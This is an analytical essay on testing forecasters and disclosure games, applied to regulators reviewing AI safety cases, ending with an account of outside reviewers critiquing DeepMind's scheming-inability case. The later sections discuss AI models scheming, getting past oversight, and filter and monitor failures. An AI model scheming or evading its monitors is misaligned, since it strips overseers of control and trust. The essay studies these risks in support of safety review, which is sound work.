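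First-category sets are small in a topological sense. A set of weather sequences is nowhere dense if any finite record can be extended by a few more days so that no sequence in the set matches the extended record. A first-category set is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets.

This kind of smallness has little to do with probability. The sequences in which the share of wet days converges form a first-category set, although a fair coin is certain to produce one of them. The sequences on which Alice would reject the fair-coin theory are topologically "most" sequences, but a fair coin has no chance of producing any of them. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes it must be close to the truth.

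They also state a limit on every test that rarely rejects the truth. For any such test and any finite list of processes that might govern the weather, Bob can choose his theory at random in a way that makes Alice unlikely to reject it, whichever process on the list is the real one. Against the global category test, he doesn't even need to randomize. If there are ten candidate processes, he can announce their average, which is the theory that one of the ten, picked at random on the first day, governs the weather from then on. If that theory were true, the test would have zero chance of rejecting it. That chance is the average of the chances of rejection under the ten processes, so all ten must be zero. Bob is therefore sure to pass under each of the ten, without knowing which is right.

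Alice also has to examine the whole theory, including its forecasts for weather that never occurs. The basic version of the test needs an infinite record to reach a verdict. Olszewski and Sandroni show how to modify it so that it rejects after finitely many days, but the modified version has a small chance of rejecting a true theory, and nobody can say in advance how many days it will take. They don't recommend the test, partly because a less pessimistic Bob might still sign a contract based on it. But Alice can add the basic version to any test she already uses, because it never leaves a truthful expert worse off.

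The tester can at least work out her verdict. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg had found a nonmanipulable test in 2006, but its existence depended on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that standard mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. Under their test, if Bob forecast each day's rain as a separate flip of a fair coin and it then rained on all but every third day, no calculation could determine whether he had passed.

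Alice can test experts better if she has beliefs of her own. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), she starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each process that might govern the weather, and updates it as data arrive. She then compares how well Bob's theory and her own updated forecasts fit the data. Under her prior, this test is very likely to separate informed experts from uninformed ones. The drawback is that she rejects some informed experts, in cases where she would soon have learned the true probabilities without them.

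### An expert who can learn more

The urn contract failed when the informed expert found the colours evenly mixed. Whitmeyer and Zhang let this expert learn more, at a cost, before he commits himself. They show that a contract based on plain falsifiability can then screen out uninformed experts.

In a simple example, one of two outcomes will occur, and Bob has to call one of them impossible. Alice pays him 250 and charges him a penalty of 600 if that outcome occurs. An informed Bob thinks the two are equally likely, but he can buy a signal for 50 that is right three times in four. If he follows it, he has a 1 in 4 chance of the penalty and expects 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. An ignorant Bob, who can't buy the signal, can toss a coin. He then has a 1 in 2 chance of the penalty whichever outcome occurs, and expects 250 − 300 = −50.

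Unlike the urn contract, this one works for a range of rewards. Any reward between 200 and 300 keeps the informed Bob and deters the ignorant one, because the signal cuts the expected penalty by 150 and costs only 50. With a penalty below 200, the signal would not be worth buying, and no reward would do both.

The ignorant Bob must also be unable to get the signal, since with it he too would expect to gain 50. And he must have no strong opinions. Suppose he has a hunch, perhaps baseless, that one of the two outcomes has only a 10% chance. If he calls that outcome impossible, he expects to gain 250 − 60 = 190, so he signs. Alice could cut the reward, but below 200 she would lose the informed expert, and at 200 the ignorant Bob with the hunch would still expect to gain 140. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that screening can fail in this way when the ignorant expert holds beliefs that Alice doesn't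 know.

### Setting experts against each other

With a single expert, Alice had no way to know what a good score would be. Now she can compare that expert's score with that of a second expert, Carol. Each day Alice records the probability that each expert gave to what happened. She multiplies each expert's probabilities together, then divides one product by the other. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio.

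*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) turns this ratio into a score from 0 to 1. In one of its examples, the true chance of rain is 50% each day, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's product is about 135 times the second's, which gives the first a score of 0.99. Both forecasters are wrong, and Alice can use the score only to judge which of them is less wrong.

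Bob cannot beat an informed Carol with a lottery. Suppose the true chance of rain today is $p$, Carol says $p$ and Bob says $q$. If it rains, the ratio of his product to hers is multiplied by $q/p$, and otherwise by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. On average the multiplier is

$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1,$$

so no choice of $q$ lets him expect to gain on her. It follows that the chance of his product ever reaching 20 times hers is at most 1 in 20. If his forecasts keep differing from the truth, he falls far behind. When the true chance is 70% every day and he always says 50%, a typical 100 days with 70 wet ones leaves his product about 3,700 times smaller than Carol's.

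In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein use this kind of reasoning to prove that Alice can identify which of the two experts is informed, to any desired degree of precision, within a fixed and finite time. She doesn't need to know anything about the weather or ask what either expert would have forecast in other circumstances. But one of the two must actually be informed. Alice may also fail to tell them apart if the ignorant expert's forecasts happen to be close to the truth, though his forecasts are then about as useful as his rival's.

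*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead extends the calibration test to several experts. Alice groups the days by the pair of forecasts she received. On the days when one expert put the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and the other at 30%, unemployment can't have risen both 40% and 30% of the time. If they repeatedly disagree like this, at least one of them must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. With such an expert present, an ignorant one fails under most true processes, in the same weak sense of "most" as in the global category test: the exceptions form a topologically small set.

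It is harder to design a test that works when every expert is ignorant. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reports that Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that two uninformed experts can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, even if Alice has endless data. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two ignorant experts can't both pass, except on a topologically small set of outcomes. The experts forecast ranges, such as 30% to 40%, and the observed frequency has to fall strictly inside the range, so an informed expert can fail because the true probability is exactly 40%. The ranges matter because *Testing Multiple Forecasters* also shows that ignorant experts can jointly manipulate tests that allow precise predictions.

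Barreras and Riascos use the experts' doubts about each other, and need only one observation. Alice pays each expert the difference between his Brier score and his rival's, measured so that higher is better, plus a small bonus. An informed expert can't expect to score worse than his rival, so he expects at least the bonus. An ignorant one has to worry that the rival knows the truth. Suppose Bob thinks that the chance of rain could be 20% or 80%. His safest forecast is 50%, and against an informed rival he then expects to lose 0.18 on the scores. A bonus of 0.1 leaves him with −0.08, so he declines. (The bonus given in the paper's proof would be 0.36 here, which is too large, because Bob could say 50% and expect a profit.)

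This contract works even if neither expert is informed, as long as each believes that the other might be. It fails if the two give identical forecasts, because both then collect the bonus, so they can defeat it by agreeing on a forecast beforehand. To set the bonus, Alice also has to know something about what Bob considers possible.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, even when an informed expert is present, no test always ranks the correct forecaster above every possible rival. Such a test exists only for sets of processes where, for any two, the data one produces in the long run could not have come from the other. Comparative tests of forecasts usually give experts a reason to report their best estimate, but *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that this advantage doesn't carry over to experts who make decisions when the tester never sees what would have happened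 if they had decided otherwise.

### Permitting fewer theories

So far Bob could announce any theory, and Alice had promised to accept any that was true. Alice can instead limit her promise to certain theories. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) permits only theories of a kind that statisticians ordinarily use, in which the data gradually reveal an unknown quantity that predicts future frequencies. An example is the theory that it rains with the same unknown probability every day.

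Al-Najjar and colleagues' test requires the expert to name a date, $T$, by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Someone who knows that rain has a fixed probability can name day 10,000, because by then the share of wet days will be within about one percentage point of that probability 95% of the time. An uninformed expert doesn't know how long he needs, because the weather might look settled until the date he names and then change, and the same could happen with any later date. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that an expert who knows the process passes the test and that an uninformed expert cannot manipulate it.

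They also prove that no such test is possible if Bob can announce any theory. Alice therefore has to know beforehand that the real process belongs to the permitted class. If the climate is slowly warming, a rule that admits only theories with a fixed chance of rain excludes the expert who is right. Sandroni and Shmaya's test for exchangeable theories, in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter, needs a similar restriction.

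### Making experts accept well-supported claims

Alice can also restrict how Bob responds to evidence about a single claim, as *Claim validation* (Al-Najjar, Pomatto and Sandroni, 2014) does. The paper starts from David Hume, who doubted long before Popper that evidence could ever validate a general claim. An expert who agrees with Hume can see a million white swans and still decline to say that the next million will probably be white.

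*Claim Validation* proves that experts who are free to remain sceptical in this way can avoid rejection strategically. If Alice requires them to conclude that a claim is probably true once the evidence for it is strong enough, she can use a test to reject ignorant experts. This works for a similar reason to the swan contract. An ignorant expert has to commit himself at some point, and he risks seeing a black swan just afterwards. An informed expert runs little risk, because if he truthfully says that a claim is 95% likely, it will turn out false only 5% of the time.

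This gives Alice a practical reason to want experts to accept general claims, whether or not Hume was right about the logic. But her rule can force an expert to accept a claim he has good grounds to doubt. If one swan in a million is black, he is right to reject "all swans are white" even after seeing 100,000 white ones, but a tester who thinks 100,000 is enough evidence would make him accept it.

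| Approach | What Alice needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Swan contract | Unlimited time, and an ignorant Bob who judges by the worst case | Bob is more hopeful, or cares little about distant losses |
| Global category test | Bob's complete theory, including forecasts for weather that never occurs | The truth is on a finite list of processes that Bob knows |
| Test based on a prior | Her own probabilities for the possible processes, and a willingness to reject some informed experts | Her prior is badly wrong |
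| Falsifiability with further learning | An informed expert who can get useful evidence that an ignorant one can't | The ignorant expert has a strong hunch she doesn't know about |
| Comparing rivals' forecasts | At least one informed expert among them | All of them are ignorant |
| Paying for the better score | Experts who each fear that the other is informed | The experts agree on a forecast beforehand |
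| Restricted theories | Knowledge that the true process belongs to a learnable class | The true process is outside the class |
| Required acceptance of claims | The authority to say when evidence is sufficient | An informed expert has good reason to stay sceptical |

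## How far the proofs apply to a safety review

A regulator reviewing a safety case is in much the same position as Alice. The developer knows the system far better than the regulator, wants approval, and makes claims that may only be tested later. But Alice has endless data and can set any penalty, and her Bob may know nothing. These differences make a real regulator's job harder in some ways and easier in others.

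### The theorem starts where vagueness ends

In the urn example, Bob's safest answer is that any colour is possible. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that Alice can't reject that claim whatever she draws, so they have her demand a falsifiable one. "The model poses low risk" is the safety-case equivalent of "any colour is possible", and a regulator applying the same rule would dismiss it at the start.

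The theorem therefore describes what a developer can still do once vague claims are banned. For example, a developer who knows nothing about the model can promise that nobody will use it to shut down a national power grid before the end of March, and this promise satisfies the ban. The theorem doesn't show that vague claims win approval, or that banning them is pointless.

Popper's rule would exclude useful claims about chance, such as the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 attacks will succeed, so a regulator would need a looser rule. The regulator has to treat very unlikely results as refutations, as Cournot proposed. This alone doesn't screen out ignorant experts, since Olszewski and Sandroni report that contracts based on common statistical tests, such as calibration, also fail to do so.

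### Prose, private knowledge and limited fines

In the model, a theory consists only of its predictions. A safety case is mostly prose with a few numbers, which makes its predictions harder for a regulator to test. The global category test, for example, requires forecasts even for weather that never occurs, and no developer could give a probability for every possible sequence of incidents. A developer can also reinterpret its prose afterwards, while Bob can't revise his theory.

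But a safety case also gives reasons for its claims, which Bob never has to do. A regulator can ask why the developer expects so few attacks to succeed, read the test logs and look for reasons the argument might fail. A developer that had picked its number at random would also have to invent evidence for it. The theorems don't cover a tester who can examine the argument, and being able to do so is probably a regulator's largest advantage over Alice.

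Real developers also know a lot about their models, and they can choose what to report. Suppose the company with the AI assistant has privately tried 20 kinds of attack and found that the model resists 17 and fails against 3. It promises that the model will resist those 17 and doesn't mention the other 3. The promise is precise and true, and it will pass any test. A company that knew nothing and picked 17 kinds at random would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of avoiding all three weaknesses. Selective reporting therefore works better than ignorance, and it doesn't require a lottery. However, the regulator can demand the company's private test records, while an ignorant Bob has none to hand over.

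The theorem holds even though Alice can set any penalty. A regulator deters even less if the law caps its fines. If approval is worth $100 million and the largest fine is $10 million, the developer gains $90 million even if its claim is certain to fail. Withdrawing the approval would cost the developer more, because its income would stop too, but the harm may already have happened by then.

A regulator has more freedom to say no than Alice does in the proofs, where she must offer terms that every informed expert would accept. The regulator can demand evidence that some honest developers won't have, and accept that some safe systems will stay off the market as a result.

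Alice can wait for the data before she judges Bob, but a regulator has to decide whether to approve a release before any result can contradict the developer's claim. The observation that would refute the claim may be the disaster that the review was supposed to prevent. Releasing a system in stages helps, because the regulator can see how it performs with a thousand users before deciding about a million.

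### Ten quiet years

For the most serious accidents, waiting wouldn't help much anyway. Suppose the developer of a chemical plant puts the yearly chance of a major accident at 1 in 10,000, while a critic puts it at 1 in 100. Ten years pass without an accident. The probabilities of that record under the two estimates are

$$(1-0.0001)^{10}\approx 0.999 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-0.01)^{10}\approx 0.904.$$

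The developer's estimate fits the record only 1.1 times as well as the critic's, so someone who began by giving each estimate a 50% chance of being right should now give the developer's about 52%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses a period without failure as an example of good news about a system, meaning that it should raise anyone's confidence unless they were already certain. In this case, the increase is small.

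An accident would be far more informative. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is 0.1% on the developer's estimate and 9.6% on the critic's, so an accident would favour the critic's estimate by a factor of about 96. An accident-free record would take about 300 years to favour the developer's estimate by even a factor of 20. Ten identical plants could accumulate those 300 years of operation in three decades if their accidents were independent.

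The same calculation shows how much testing a claim needs. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs about $3/p$ clean trials in a row, enough to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Chance of 10 clean trials at that rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
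|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 29,956 |

A developer can therefore show that a filter fails less than 1 time in 1,000 by running about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the filter fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total. The trials also have to be independent, because a tester may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of one request than from the first.

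Setting rival experts against each other doesn't solve the shortage of data. The contract designed by Barreras and Riascos can work with one observation, but the stakes become tiny when the event is rare. When Bob thought the chance of rain could be 20% or 80%, he expected to score 0.18 worse than an informed rival. If he thinks the chance of an accident could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, his best forecast is halfway between them, and he expects to score only about 0.00005 worse. Alice would have to multiply every payment by about 3,700 to deter him as strongly.

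A regulator can learn more from precursors, the smaller and more frequent failures that come before a disaster. Suppose an attacker can use the AI assistant against a power station only if a filter lets the request through, a monitor misses the conversation and the staff react too late. The developer claims that these failures happen 1 time in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, an attempt succeeds 1 time in a million. Testing that figure directly would take about 3 million attempts with no success, but testing the three rates separately would take about 3,000, 300 and 30 trials with no failure.

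The filter and the monitor may not fail independently, because wording that gets past one may also get past the other. If the monitor misses half the requests that get past the filter, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as the developer claimed. The developer should therefore test the monitor on requests that have already got past the filter. Collecting 300 of them would take about 300,000 attempts if the filter fails at the claimed rate. That is many attempts, but only a tenth of what the direct test would need. This test also covers only one route to a disaster, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

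### Assuming the worst about what is unsaid

A regulator can test a developer's claims, and can also draw conclusions from what the developer leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a sufficiently sceptical reader can put a vague writer at a disadvantage. Milgrom describes a "persuasion game", which could be played by a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm can conceal any of its data but can't misreport it. Its report must be true, but can be anything from exact to so vague that it rules nothing out.

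Suppose each developer privately knows its model's safety grade, from 0 to 5, and can prove it. All grades are equally common. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average grade, 2.5, every developer with a 3, 4 or 5 will reveal its grade. The silent ones now have an average grade of 1, so those with a 2 will reveal theirs too. That lowers the average to 0.5, so those with a 1 will do the same. Only developers with a 0 have no reason to reveal their grade. Economists call this unravelling. The same happens with vague reports. If the regulator treats "at least a 2" as a 2, that report makes a developer with a 4 look worse than it is and doesn't help a developer with a 2.

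Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the reader can detect when information is missing. The regulator therefore has to know which tests the developer ran, or at least that it ran some. False reports must also be impossible, or risky enough that no developer submits one.

The theory also covers a narrower kind of vagueness than the kind found in safety cases. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) defines a vague message as one that covers several possibilities but leaves no doubt about what they are. For example, when a college ranked tenth calls itself a "top 10" college, a reader who assumes the worst will assume it is tenth. "Low risk" has no stated limit, so a sceptical regulator doesn't know what to assume. The regulator could set the limit itself, for example by announcing that it will read any unquantified claim of low risk as a yearly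 accident rate of 1 in 100. A developer with evidence of a lower rate would then have a reason to provide it.

Unravelling also fails if the developer may not know its model's grade. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits this exception to the economist Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that sellers of low-quality goods can hide among sellers who have no information. Suppose half of all developers have never had their models graded, and the regulator can't tell which. If developers with a 0 or a 1 also stay silent, the average grade among all silent developers is 2. A developer with a 0 is therefore treated as having a 2 if it stays silent, and the regulator can't correct this without being unfair to developers who don't know their grade.

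This exception matters a great deal for AI, because developers often don't know how large a risk is. A regulator can narrow the exception by requiring a test, since a developer that has run the test can't claim not to know the result. Required tests don't help with risks that nobody knows how to measure.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, reports that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) gives one explanation. It shows that firms may keep quiet even when disclosure is free if their products have several qualities and customers value them differently. A single regulator that states its priorities should be less exposed to this problem than a market.

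Deversi and colleagues tested how people interpret vague messages, with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and sent a message to a receiver, who guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guess was accurate, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In one version, senders could send any range that contained the number. A sender who saw a 2 typically wrote "between 2 and 5". After vague messages or silence, receivers guessed on average a quarter of the way up the possible range, although the number was only 13% of the way up. About 57% of receivers read the messages sceptically, and most of the others guessed the middle of the range.

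In the other version, senders had to give the exact number or stay silent. They disclosed less often, in 51.5% of rounds instead of 75%, but the naive receivers made smaller mistakes. Across all receivers, the improvement was clear only in the roughly 70% of rounds in which senders acted as the theory predicted. A regulator could do better by requiring an exact figure and treating silence as grounds for refusal. Germany's main consumer-testing organisation, Stiftung Warentest, has a related rule that a company advertising a verdict of "very good" must also print the exact mark.

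### Vagueness that no reader can remove

Sceptical reading depends on evidence that someone can check, but parts of a safety case are judgements that nobody can verify. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) models statements that cannot be verified. The truth is either 0 or 1, which here could stand for a dangerous system and a safe one. The developer sends a message anywhere from 0 to 1, and the regulator understands it with some random error. The regulator then chooses a response as close to the truth as it can, while the developer wants a response that is higher than the truth by $b$, which measures their conflict of interest.

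Let $\theta$ be the share of systems that are safe and $\sigma$ the size of the typical error. When $b=\tfrac12$ and $\theta>\tfrac12$, a developer with a safe system sends 1, and a developer with a dangerous one sends

$$m_0=\max\left\{0,\;1-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}\right\}.$$

If three quarters of systems are safe and $\sigma$ is 0.5, this is about 0.26. The developer could admit the danger more clearly by sending 0, but it moves its message towards what a safe developer would say. The regulator allows for this, but it can't tell whether a particular message sounded reassuring because the system is safe or because of the random error. Blume and Board prove that a greater conflict of interest produces more of this deliberate vagueness, at least near stable equilibria.

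They also find that loose language can help the regulator. Suppose $b$ is 0.6, so a developer with a dangerous system would like a response of 0.6. If developers could say only "safe" or "dangerous", and both statements were perfectly clear and believed, this developer would say "safe", because a response of 1 is closer to 0.6 than a response of 0 is. Every developer would then say "safe", and the regulator would learn nothing. With less exact language and enough safe systems, a developer with a dangerous system can make an intermediate claim that gets a middling response, and the regulator learns a little.

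Precision is therefore most valuable in claims that someone can check. If a regulator demands an exact probability for something nobody can measure, it may receive the same reassuring number from every developer. People can also disagree about what the words mean. *Vagueness of Language* (Chiba, 2019) extends a later model by Blume and Board in which such disagreement remains even in equilibrium.

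### Can a regulator stay sceptical?

A regulator that can withhold a licence can assume the worst about unquantified claims. But if it refuses every case that contains one, it will turn away developers who are honestly uncertain, and their customers and investors will complain. Developers who expect the regulator to give in have little reason to be precise. It is even harder for a company's own leaders to be sceptical when they make the decision, as they have for most AI models, because they also want to release the model.

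Readers may not notice what they should be sceptical about. The University of Mannheim, in an article about political parties, reports that voters tend to recognise silence and internal contradictions as ambiguous but often miss the ambiguity of vague catchphrases. Professional reviewers should do better. The receivers in Munich learned to be more sceptical over the 15 rounds, but they saw the true number after every round. Someone who accepts "low risk" in a safety case may wait decades to find out whether it was true.

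A regulator also must decide how much of its standard to reveal. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) analyses a manager who submits a report and an auditor who can veto it. In one example, the auditor knows a number between 1 and 9 that determines which reports she will accept. If she says nothing, the manager submits a report of 8, and she rejects it whenever her number is below 5. If she reveals the exact number, he submits reports that she accepts but that give her only the minimum payoff. If she tells him only a range that contains the number, both do better than if she says nothing. For a safety regulator, this could mean publishing how it will read vague claims while keeping some details of its tests private.

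### Refusals leave no evidence

A more sceptical regulator will refuse more systems, and nobody finds out what a refused system would have done. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* examines whether an observer can still tell who has better judgement. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options, an adviser recommends one, and the observer sees only the result of the option chosen. In the version closest to a safety review, the decision-maker either approves a risky project or refuses it, and refusing has a known result.

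Suppose that refusing a project is always worth 2 and approving it is worth either 1 or 3. An adviser and a decision-maker both give their honest opinion. In a third of cases they agree to refuse. In another third they agree to approve, and the project turns out to be worth 3 in 80% of those cases. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends approval but the decision-maker refuses. The paper shows that this record fits two opposite explanations. If the adviser knows more, the disputed projects would have been worth 2.6 on average, and refusing them was a mistake. If the decision-maker knows more, they would have been worth 1.8 on average, and she was right to refuse. More data of the same kind would never show which explanation is correct.

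The paper then supposes that both people care only about being judged the better informed. It focuses on tests that score each decision and average the scores. If the decision-maker acts first and the adviser responds, no such test can identify the better-informed person. An adviser who knows that a refusal was wrong cannot prove it.

If the adviser speaks first, there is a test that scores the adviser only when the project is approved, by how good the advice turned out to be. But the test gives the decision-maker a reason to approve a project she expects to fail, because its failure would show that she knew better than the adviser who recommended it.

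A test also exists if the two people choose at the same time, but it too leads to worse decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. Under the paper's test, the decision-maker scores well by matching the adviser's choice, and the adviser scores well by choosing differently. More is at stake when the decision-maker takes the better option, so she chooses it only 10% of the time. The paper proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed person can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. A more complicated test can avoid this loss by using only a shrinking share of the decisions to compare the two people.

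These results show why a list of approvals and refusals is a poor way to judge a regulator or an AI company's internal reviewers. They don't mean that regulators will approve dangerous systems to win arguments, since real regulators care about more than their record. The model also assumes a long series of decisions whose outcomes are known immediately. In safety, outcomes usually become known late, but according to the paper, its negative results should still hold in that case.

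It suggests asking both people to forecast the consequences of the decision actually taken, and comparing their errors. The better-informed person then makes smaller errors in the long run. But after a refusal, both would correctly forecast that the project will have no effects, so only approvals would show who is better informed. To learn about the systems it refuses, a regulator has to measure something that doesn't depend on their release. For example, an outside laboratory can count how many attacks on a model succeed, even if the model is never released.

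## What close readings of published safety cases found

The economists' proofs leave out the developer's reasons, but reviewers of a real safety case can read and question them. Google DeepMind has published one of the most explicit safety cases for an AI model. In April 2026, six outside reviewers reported on their attempt to find flaws in it.

### An argument in two steps

DeepMind published its safety case in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into two branches.

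One branch says what a misaligned model, meaning one with the wrong aims, would need in order to cause severe harm. It would need "top human-level" stealth, the ability to get round oversight as well as the most skilled people can. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means roughly that it knows what it is, where it is running and who is watching. The other branch uses test results to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If $H$ stands for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

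$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg(S \wedge A), \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. The critic can look for a way to cause severe harm without stealth or without awareness, or for signs that the model has both. Either search could succeed, as long as the terms have fixed meanings.

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the logic claim by claim, read the cited literature, weighed the test results and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

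The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards finding it safe. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create the review method they used, and some of their complaints are that DeepMind did not follow that method's rules. A team working this way will produce a long list of faults for almost any document, so the individual faults matter more than their number.

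### How bad is "severe"?

DeepMind's case gives no threshold for severe harm. Another DeepMind paper from 2025 describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the threshold for society to decide. Barrett and colleagues could not review a claim about an undefined property, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

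The definition determines what counts as evidence against the case. DeepMind's requirement for stealth rests on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples and found two especially clear ones, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

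Of these two, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. If severe harm has to "significantly harm humanity", DeepMind could dismiss both.

DeepMind could also reply that these were accidents, while its case is about deliberate sabotage. Its text often limits the claim to severe harm "via scheming". But in the diagram of the formal argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would stop severe harm of any kind. The abstract has a third version, that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. DeepMind could therefore respond to a refutation of the broad claim by saying that it meant the narrow one.

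The two accidents weaken the premise about human oversight because they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. A saboteur with the same access could make such a change on purpose, but the accidents don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done so.

### Which system, where and for how long?

The top claim refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", but DeepMind never says exactly what X and Y are. DeepMind's tests mostly examined the model alone. In real use, other software gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and people approve some of its actions. To work out what the claim might cover, Barrett and colleagues drew their own diagram of the deployed system, with 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered one of them.

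The other ten could change the result. A model may not need to work out where it is running if the surrounding software provides that information. It may not need much stealth if that software splits a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. If the complete system caused harm, the wording would let DeepMind say that its claim was only about the model.

DeepMind is just as unclear about where the model would be deployed. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind doesn't say which teams would use the model or who would monitor it.

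The case has a time limit of sorts, since it extends to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but DeepMind doesn't say what a model would have to do during those months for the case to lapse. The reviewers wanted an explicit argument about which observed behaviour would make the case invalid. They considered this important because DeepMind is trying to build the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. An assistant that understands its surroundings and can plan ahead is more useful, but also better able to scheme.

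### Analogies and repeated tests

DeepMind labels its evidence for the premise about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither. They found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. From this, DeepMind infers that an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do the same.

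This analogy holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies watch AI agents as closely as they watch employees, and if AI resembles people in the relevant ways. DeepMind itself questions the last two conditions, noting that AI can act faster than people and that companies may oversee it less strictly to save money.

DeepMind cites "expert consensus" for its premise about situational awareness, but neither of the two works it refers to supports the claim that experts agree on a minimum level of awareness. One describes how a model might come to deceive its overseers but doesn't say how much awareness it would need. The other says that awareness helps a model deceive people, but also discusses alignment failures that require no awareness.

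DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness. Nine check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative and thought two others were weak evidence against the safety case. In one of those two, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught.

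The reviewers concluded that the results give moderate support to the claim that the model does badly at these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. They considered expressing this as likelihood ratios but decided the numbers would be too subjective. Their rating of "weak" is therefore also an expert judgement, and they did not state what result would change it.

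They add that systems capable of severe harm usually have to keep their probability of failure to around one in a billion. A developer relying on tests alone would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that with 95% confidence.

### Why the reviewers had something to attack

Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing an AI model, and most of their criticisms depend on that explicitness. They could bring up CrowdStrike because DeepMind had stated its premise about human oversight separately, and they could count how many tests examined the same ability because DeepMind had published the tests. The review lists 20 defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument. DeepMind had already raised 10 of them.

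DeepMind says its defeaters are important, but it expects the case to hold in the near future. It doesn't estimate how much risk they leave or explain why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers reply that a finished case should have no unresolved defeaters unless someone has assessed and accepted the remaining risk.

If regulators applied that standard carelessly, a developer who listed ten doubts would look worse than one who listed none. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that public criticism may discourage companies from publishing safety cases. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving credit for each disclosed doubt and treating an empty list as a sign that the developer hadn't looked for any.

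It is also unclear whether DeepMind based any decision on this case. The document describing the released model cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, many of the gaps they found are ordinary unfinished work.

### Replacing the words with numbers

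In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried to repair the case. Barrett and Bloomfield also co-wrote this paper, so it continues the review rather than checking it independently. The team imagined a robot manufacturer that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and asked whether the company could reuse DeepMind's argument.

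They replaced "severe harm" with a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The new top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm over the next three months. The Knight Capital loss was 46 times the $10 million threshold, so it would clearly count.

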